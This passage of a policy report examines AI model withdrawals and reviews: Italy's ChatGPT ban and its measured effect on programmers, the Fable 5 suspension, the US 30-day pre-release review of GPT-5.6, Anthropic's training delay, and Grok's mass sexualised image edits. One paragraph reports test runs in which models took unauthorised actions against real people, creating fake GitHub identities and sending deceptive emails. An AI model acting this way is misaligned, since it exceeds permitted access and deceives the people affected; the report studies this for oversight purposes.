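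The Garante therefore lost its case largely because of delay. On the court's reasoning, a final decision before 15 February 2024 would have survived this objection, and the Garante had had more than ten months since the ban to make one. A slow regulator gives a company more time to set up a European base and get it recognised. The law firm commentary ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the choice of base, and the speed of getting it recognised, "a strategic lever for risk management".

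This is a first-instance judgment by a single judge, who split the legal costs because the questions were new. ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's Data Protection Commission to take up the substance. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine and "zero survivors" for generative AI across Europe. It also argues that the Garante's findings were hard to contest on the merits, but questions the amount, which was not far below the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company that had collected images of people's faces on a mass scale.

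Italian users regained access to ChatGPT within a month. OpenAI contested only the 2024 decision, so the suspension was never at issue in court. In the summer of 2026, the people whose data OpenAI had used for training were still waiting to learn whether that use was lawful.

### What Italian programmers lost

The studies of the ban all use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and where public projects keep a time-stamped record of every change. The studies all use difference-in-differences, with Italians as the affected group.

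In their first paper, from April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 8,000 users and looked mainly at releases, the finished versions of a program published for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban. The difference disappeared over the next three business days. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's country, rose sharply in Italy, as did use of the anonymising network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time finding ways around the ban.

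The 50% figure is often quoted but quite fragile. Releases are rare, and the fall was from about 2.4% a day to 1.2%. The standard error is consistent with a true fall of anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The paper's three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without a listed organisation.

A second paper replaced the first. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, expanded the sample to over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and looked at the four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output didn't change significantly. The effects differed by experience, which they judged by the age of a user's account:

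- Less experienced users, with accounts opened in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day in the first two business days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their changes.
- Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer *issues*, the entries in a project's list of bugs and requests. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell from about 2% to 1.2%, a result that is only weakly significant.

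Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices made surprising gains because ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners were slow to notice. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. They matched Italians with similar users abroad and counted each person's weekly new projects, code changes and proposed changes. During the ban, Italians' count was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. Italians averaged about six such actions a week, so the loss was roughly 0.4 of an action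 per person per week.

Output fell by 15.2% among novices, defined as the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant loss. The number of programming languages that people used for the first time fell by 8.4%, though this result is also only weakly significant.

Italian programmers' code reviews for other people, bug reports and discussions did not change significantly during the ban, but rose 9.6% above their earlier level once it ended. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for programmers to help each other. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return should only have restored the old level. Some other difference between Italy and its neighbours that spring may account for part of the increase.

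The two teams disagree about beginners, and the length of their studies does not explain why. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture how software gets written, but their own largest weekly loss, about 8%, was in the first week of the ban, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss. The difference must come mainly from the choice of comparison countries, the matching and how each team measured output. The teams also disagree about whether Italians could still use the chatbots Bard and Claude. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that they could, while Bonabi and colleagues state that neither had yet launched in Europe. The safest reading is that the ban reduced the average programmer's output by a few per cent at most, and that nobody knows whether beginners gained or lost.

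### The 19 days without Fable 5

The Fable 5 suspension is in one way a cleaner test, because users kept access to a good alternative from the same company. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used data on programmers' *pull requests* on GitHub, which are proposals to add code to a project. To *merge* a pull request is to accept it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could tell who had been using Fable 5.

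The affected group was 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua calculated the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days, and compared the suspension with the periods before and after it, when Fable 5 was available.

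Users quickly switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was suspended. During the first three days, 82.3% of the affected group's pull requests named Fable 5. That share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect. The affected developers did not slow down during the suspension, when they each opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after the suspension. Hua also studied five occasions in 2026 when developers chose to move to a newer Claude model, and found no gain in merge rate (−0.9 points, from −1.9 to +0.2).

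Hua's explanation is that programmers mostly give these tools work the older model can already do. That fits the data, although Hua also cites research in which each year of model progress cut the time people needed for set tasks by about 8%.

The study is careful, and it openly reports several limits that matter more for judging a withdrawal than for Hua's own question about benchmarks.

The most serious is that the merge rate had little room to rise. The affected developers merged 91.8% of all their pull requests within a week during the suspension, so a better model could have raised the rate by only about eight points. If the true effect were at the upper end of the interval, 4.3 points, Fable 5 would have prevented about half of the failures. The study cannot rule out an effect of that size, which would matter to a software company.

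Developers also judged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who wrote the change merged it in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows only that a programmer was satisfied with the code. If the weaker model produced clumsier code that its user accepted, the merge rate would not reflect it. Hua looked for later reversals, which would suggest bad code, and found them in 0.3% of merged changes for both models. A count of failed automatic tests pointed the other way, with more failures when Fable 5 was available, but it had no comparison group.

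The sample is also narrow because it covers only public code. Among merged pull requests made with Claude Code, only about 1% name the model in their description. The estimate for the affected group during the suspension uses about 7% of their pull requests. When Hua analyzed all the pull requests these developers opened, the effect was +0.5 points, but Fable 5 contributed to so few of them that a real effect would be hard to detect. Giving each developer equal weight in this larger set, so that the busiest no longer dominated, raised the estimate to +3.6 points (interval +0.1 to +7.1). Only this version of the suspension's merge-rate analysis reached statistical significance, and one such result among so many could easily be chance. It does suggest that the typical user may have lost more than the average pull request shows.

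Finally, Fable 5 had been public for only three days. No team had reorganized its work around it, and the 297 were by definition people quick to try new tools and probably quick to drop them. A withdrawal after a year of use could have different effects. Italy's four-week ban came four months after ChatGPT's launch, and Bonabi and colleagues measured larger losses there.

### Why the losses look small

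A good substitute reduces *b*, the daily benefit lost, but users still have to switch. In Italy, they could use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that stayed available, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether Copilot had reduced the ban's effect. The loss was 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in others. They consider these figures too close to indicate much switching, although switching would produce a gap in this direction. For Fable 5 users, the alternative was a model that had been Anthropic's best public one until three days earlier.

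Suppose a user loses one day's work by switching to a substitute that is 5% less productive. The user then loses 1.95 days of work in a 19-day withdrawal and 1.15 in a three-day one, so a withdrawal less than a sixth as long still causes more than half the loss. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the first Italian result, a sharp dip followed by recovery within a week. For users with a good substitute, a regulator can therefore save as much work by giving notice as by speeding up the review. A few days' warning, which the Fable 5 users did not get, would let users switch at a convenient time.

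The studies' estimates of *b* therefore apply only to users who had an alternative. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many firms forbid VPNs on work machines, and the loss may be larger in those firms.

Some losses would not appear in this kind of data even if they were large, most clearly in security work. The seven-day clock in Hua's study starts when a developer opens a pull request. If a team finds a dangerous flaw two weeks late because it lacked the better model, then repairs it within an hour, the repair counts as a success. The data would also omit the vetted partners who lost Mythos 5 wherever their code is private.

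Abandoned plans also go unrecorded, since a project that nobody starts produces no pull requests. *Beyond Code* reports a fall in new programming languages during the ban and a 9.9% rise in newly started projects after it, which hint at such plans. Neither finding covers a firm like Legion LegalTech, which had to decide whether to rebuild its platform on another model.

Trust is even harder to measure. After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the affected group's pull requests named it, compared with 82.3% before the withdrawal. Some of these developers may have grown wary of a model that could suddenly become unavailable. But Anthropic capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 until 7 July and released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from distrust rather than the cap or a preference for another model. If businesses decide never to depend on a single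 American model again, the effect will appear in their purchasing decisions over several years.

The studies estimate what users lost while ChatGPT was off, but none of them measures the harm to privacy that the ban prevented. The new notices and the opt-out form were gains, and the form was available to people across the EU. OpenAI might have agreed to them without a shutdown, but it had not done so before the Garante acted.

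## GPT-5.6 and the 30-day US review of new models

Fable 5 and ChatGPT were already in use when officials stopped them, so their users had to find alternatives at short notice. A government can avoid this by reviewing a model before its general release, when nobody depends on it yet. The United States ordered such a review process in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised review before the official process existed. During a review, the public loses only the improvement over models already available. The developer may lose much more, because its lead over rivals is often only a few months.

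### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things.

One part of the US review is a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's cybersecurity abilities. The agencies also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

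The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end on the date the company plans to give the model to those partners. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

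The order does not provide for a verdict at the end of the 30 days. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot use the order to block a model. Another clause denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, which leaves a developer in a slow review unable to use it to demand an answer. But agencies keep all their existing powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. The bar on licensing therefore does not protect a company that declines the voluntary review from an order under another law.

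### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The government and AI companies negotiated the length of the window. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, citing two people who knew of the talks, that one draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that it "gets in the way" and could have been a "blocker" in the race with China. The version signed twelve days later set the window at 30 days.

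Whether 30 days is a sensible length depends on how quickly testers find faults. The table illustrates this by showing the share of serious faults found by the end of each window, assuming that each day of testing uncovers a fixed share of those that remain.

| Share of remaining faults found per day | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 25% | 45% | 84% |

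With fast testers, the companies' 14 days would catch most faults, and extending the review from 30 days to 90 would add two months of delay to catch about four percentage points more. With slow testers, a 30-day review would miss more than half of the faults, and the longer draft would have been easier to defend. These rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from the testers' own records. In the month Trump signed the order, the government stopped its main civilian testers from publishing their findings.

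### Thirteen days with about 20 partners

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is Sol. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that it would begin the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Quartz puts the number of partners at roughly 20. Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback on them.

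OpenAI had already applied its own safety gate and judged that Sol did not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade how dangerous a model is. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 AI chip hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

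The company still objected to the government's process, writing that this kind of access should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks. But the government did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain about what benchmarks can capture, and it used the preview to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Human testers were also still attacking the model.

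CAISI carried out the government's tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the models would go on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began on 26 June. Those 13 days are the only part of the review with public dates. Officials had seen something of the models before the preview, and any testing they did then would make the review longer than 13 days.

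Who made the decision is harder to establish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the process involved Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model. The testers probably gave evidence to politicians, who weighed it by unpublished standards.

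### Why the White House denied giving clearance

Axios' *Scoop* quotes a source who said that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the order's ban on mandatory licensing. Admitting to clearing GPT-5.6 would have meant admitting to running the kind of licensing scheme that the president had just disclaimed.

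The official was right that the order did not legally require OpenAI to wait. But when OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks under a Commerce Department letter. Any company would have had that in mind when officials asked it to hold back a model with similar abilities. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, calls the regime "informal" and complains that it has no consistent rules.

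The informal process had advantages. It ended sooner than the Fable 5 suspension, some customers had the model throughout, and everyone else kept the models they were already using. A statutory licence might have taken longer, and David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

Its great weakness is that it is hard to contest. If officials maintain that they have decided nothing, they need not give reasons, and a company has no decision to appeal. A customer that the government struck off OpenAI's list would be worse off still, and might never learn why it had been left out.

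### A framework that only some companies have seen

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and a larger group of companies discussed the completed framework at the White House the next day.

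Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, and that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This lets officials test roughly what customers will get, but the review may then delay the launch by the full 30 days. Submitting an earlier version would lose a company little time, because the review would overlap with its own testing.

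The secrecy is hardest on smaller developers. A company that did not take part in the discussions cannot tell how close its next model is to the threshold, or whether to allow a month for review in its launch plan. The order lets a developer ask about a model, but the answer covers only that model and gives little help in planning the next one.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers the wait, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The omission is also odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for these models. Since the review is voluntary, Chinese developers of open-weight models would presumably have ignored it anyway.

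### The case for secrecy

The administration's main reason for keeping parts of the evaluation secret is national security. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the White House's argument that the tests could contain classified information. This is persuasive for the tests themselves. A published list of hacking tasks would show adversaries what American agencies worry about, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold.

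The argument for secrecy is weaker for the procedure. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish who conducts the review, when the 30 days begin, how they choose trusted partners and how a company can answer a finding. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Asked about this in August, a White House official gave no security reason for withholding the framework, replying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

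Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued four federal bodies. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, according to the government's letter of 30 October, officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

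The government cited three exemptions for that text, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and advice. The first fits poorly with the August remark, which treated the framework as unclassified. The third is an odd fit for a finished document that officials had discussed with several AI companies it affects. A judge may still order part of it released. Until then, the seven pages remain closed to Congress, foreign governments and those companies' smaller competitors.

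### The testers' money and independence

CAISI has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. Transformer counts about $15 million this year by adding half of a two-year loan, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

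CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April, the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. The next director resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. Many people in Washington still rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in government.

CAISI used to publish its assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to stop while agencies carried out the executive order. Some colleagues saw this as a bid by Cairncross for control over testing. The stated reason should have lapsed once the framework was complete, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. By then the centre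 had a new name, abbreviated CAISSI, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

The silence makes it impossible for outsiders to assess the GPT-5.6 review. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety document for the model lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, or it may have found nothing.

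The British institute's work also shows that a short review can leave much undiscovered. In July, the month of GPT-5.6's public release, it ran cybersecurity evaluations in which Sol took two unauthorised actions against real people or organisations and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17. The 19 actions included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers, so ordinary customers would not have met the same behaviour. Even so, a review before release is meant to find abilities like these.

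In September the White House made it harder for the two countries' testers to work at the same time. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a *Politico* report that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American tests were finished. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Testing one after the other either lengthens the wait or leaves less time for the second tester, in this case the British institute, which has the larger budget.

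### From government review to self-policing

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets the accord as a turn away from the June order and towards what Trump called "self-policing". An interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

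CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories set deadlines of 31 December for forming internal teams and hiring outside auditors, and 31 January for having minimum standards for internal controls. None of these deadlines concerns the 30-day window, so a developer planning a spring launch now has two voluntary schemes to consider, and there is no public account of how they fit together.

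### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed its next generation of models by moving the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Dario Amodei, the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said it would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

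The 42-day delay is more than three times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview and comes much earlier. The government reviews a model just before launch, when the company has already trained it and its staff may have been using it for months. During that time, thieves can steal the weights, and a badly behaved model can do damage inside the company. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers must slow down enough to handle such risks, but still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

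Anthropic spent some of the time on visible safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

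*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic set both the original date and the new one, and alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock market listing, so the news was older than the headlines implied. It also kept shipping its existing products and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These are fair points, but the post accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees and could in principle confirm the dates.

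A self-imposed delay has one clear advantage over the government's review: the people who know the model best decide what needs fixing and can start at once. OpenAI made a similar choice on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But such a delay lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it, and rivals that don't stop gain ground. For this reason, Amodei wants legislation that would require testing and let regulators block both the release and the internal use of models with unacceptable risks.

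### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace parts of the improvised system with law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year. They published the draft two days after Trump signed the order. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also establish the centre in law, but a House budget rule limits its funding to $20 million.

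The FRONTIER Act, which the House received on 23 July, deals with the models themselves. Developers' duties would vary with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license private organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Small developers would be able to read the standard. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

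Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without them, the government might have to choose between doing nothing and ordering an emergency stop, which is close to the position officials were in with Fable 5.

Eleven bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could get a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

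## Grok's image editing: harm while regulators investigated

Fable 5, ChatGPT and GPT-5.6 were each off for at least some users while officials examined them, but Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, stayed on. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account that replies to anyone who mentions it. Around the new year of 2026, users asked that account to undress real women and children in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. Regulators took notice within days, but most opened investigations that left the tool running. Outside groups sampled the pictures as they appeared, so the daily harm can be estimated.

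### From the first warnings to the first limits

Warnings came months before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 article by the news site 404 Media about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. In August xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and requests to undress people on X grew throughout December. On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. X launched a new image-editing feature the next day, Holyrood reports.

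On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in their *New York Times* analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

Musk initially put the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X first limited the tool on the night of 8 January, by restricting image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that Grok's account would no longer, for any user, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. About half of the images in AI Forensics' sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal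 clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%.

Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, as Euronews (2026) reported.

### How many images, and who asked for them

X could count the images exactly but has not published a count, so the public figures come from samples.

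Conger and colleagues took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Applied to the total, that share gives 1.8 million over the nine days.

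The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images at random from the 11 days between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. An AI-assisted check classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that likely showed children. CCDH scaled these counts up to all 4.6 million images that Grok's account had made, and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised and that 23,338 of those appeared to show children.

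A third sample, which Bouchaud (2026) collected for *Grok Unleashed*, contains 20,000 images that about 8,500 users requested from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. Multiplying the two gives about 43% for women in minimal clothing, close to the *Times* figure, although the dates and definitions differ. About 83% of requesters appeared to be men, judging by profile pictures or first names, but only 30% of the pictures showed a face and only 27% of the usernames included a first name. Almost all mentions of Grok were replies to posts, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post.

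Random sampling error has little effect on the largest estimates. For the 65% in CCDH's sample, it is less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 of three million images. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19,000 to 28,000 images, or 1,700 to 2,600 a day.

The definitions matter far more. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, including men, while the *Times* counted only women. CCDH did not measure how many of the people shown had consented, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, and some users were surely editing pictures of themselves. The range of 200,000 to 273,000 a day therefore covers sexualised images, and the number that broke a law is unknown.

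### What a week would have changed

If X had introduced its paywall on 1 January, it would have prevented up to 78% of the images, because verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had requested 22% of them before the actual change. The table applies the 78% share to seven days at each average rate.

| Type of image | Per day | In seven days | Prevented by an earlier paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
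| Sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Sexualised images of anyone (CCDH) | 273,000 | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Sexualised images of apparent children (CCDH) | 2,100 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

These rough figures assume that subscribers and other users made the same kinds of request, and that nobody would have paid to carry on. Some users would probably have moved to Grok's separate app and website, which the paywall did not cover, and this would make the estimate too high. CCDH's average includes two quieter days before Musk's post, which would make it too low. The 14 January limit cut the share of such pictures by around four fifths, so it would have done about as well as the paywall on its own. Both limits together would have prevented roughly 95% of the pictures.

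The on/off cost model leaves out the lasting harm from images that stayed online. On 15 January, a week after the paywall, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct URL. Each day of delay therefore added images that later restrictions did not remove.

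An early limit would have lost little benefit, because X permanently ended this kind of editing after two weeks and Grok's other functions continued. Leaving the tool on in early January was a wrongful continuation. Establishing this did not require a long review, because the evidence was public and anyone could repeat the test.

### Emergency powers in Britain and the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly. The regulator, Ofcom, normally gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision, considers the company's reply and then makes a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

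The Act also lets Ofcom act faster by asking a court for "business disruption measures", which make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site or make internet providers block it. For an interim order, Ofcom must consider it likely that the company is breaking a duty and that the harm is too serious to wait until the breach is established. The court must also find the order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

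Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It has not announced an application for a court order against X. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to use that power routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

The orders suit this kind of case badly because they work through internet providers, payment firms and advertisers, so they affect the whole platform when the harm came from one feature. Ofcom also could not investigate the making of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website. The Act generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or the user can share them with others on the service.

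The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission a more flexible power. Under Article 70, it can order interim measures against a very large platform where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The order must have a time limit and requires only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The Commission could presumably have ordered X to suspend one feature and left the rest of the site alone.

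But the Commission can issue an interim order under Article 70 only after opening proceedings, which it did on 26 January, 12 days after X's second limit. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission then saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. An interim order would have made a difference only in the first days of January.

By then, the Commission had already asked X for information about Grok. It did so in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts by the chatbot, IT-Online reports. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the Commission a risk assessment before it deploys a feature with a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists whether X did this for Grok as one of its questions. heise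 states that X made no such assessment. Officials can establish that a document is missing much faster than they can show that a platform's moderation is inadequate.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that Grok comes in three variants, each either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. This counters the argument X could make that Grok is a separate product. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

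### Countries that blocked first

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, before any other country. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 15 January.

| Regulator | First steps | X's chance to reply | Effect on access to Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block on 10 January | The ministry asked for an explanation when it announced the block | Blocked, with a permanent ban threatened |
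| Malaysia | Notices on 3 and 8 January, block on 11 January | Two written replies before the block | Blocked for 12 days |
| Britain | Contact on 5 January, investigation on 12 January | One reply before the investigation, another before any final decision | None |
| EU | Order to keep records on 8 January, investigation on 26 January | A reply before any final decision | None |

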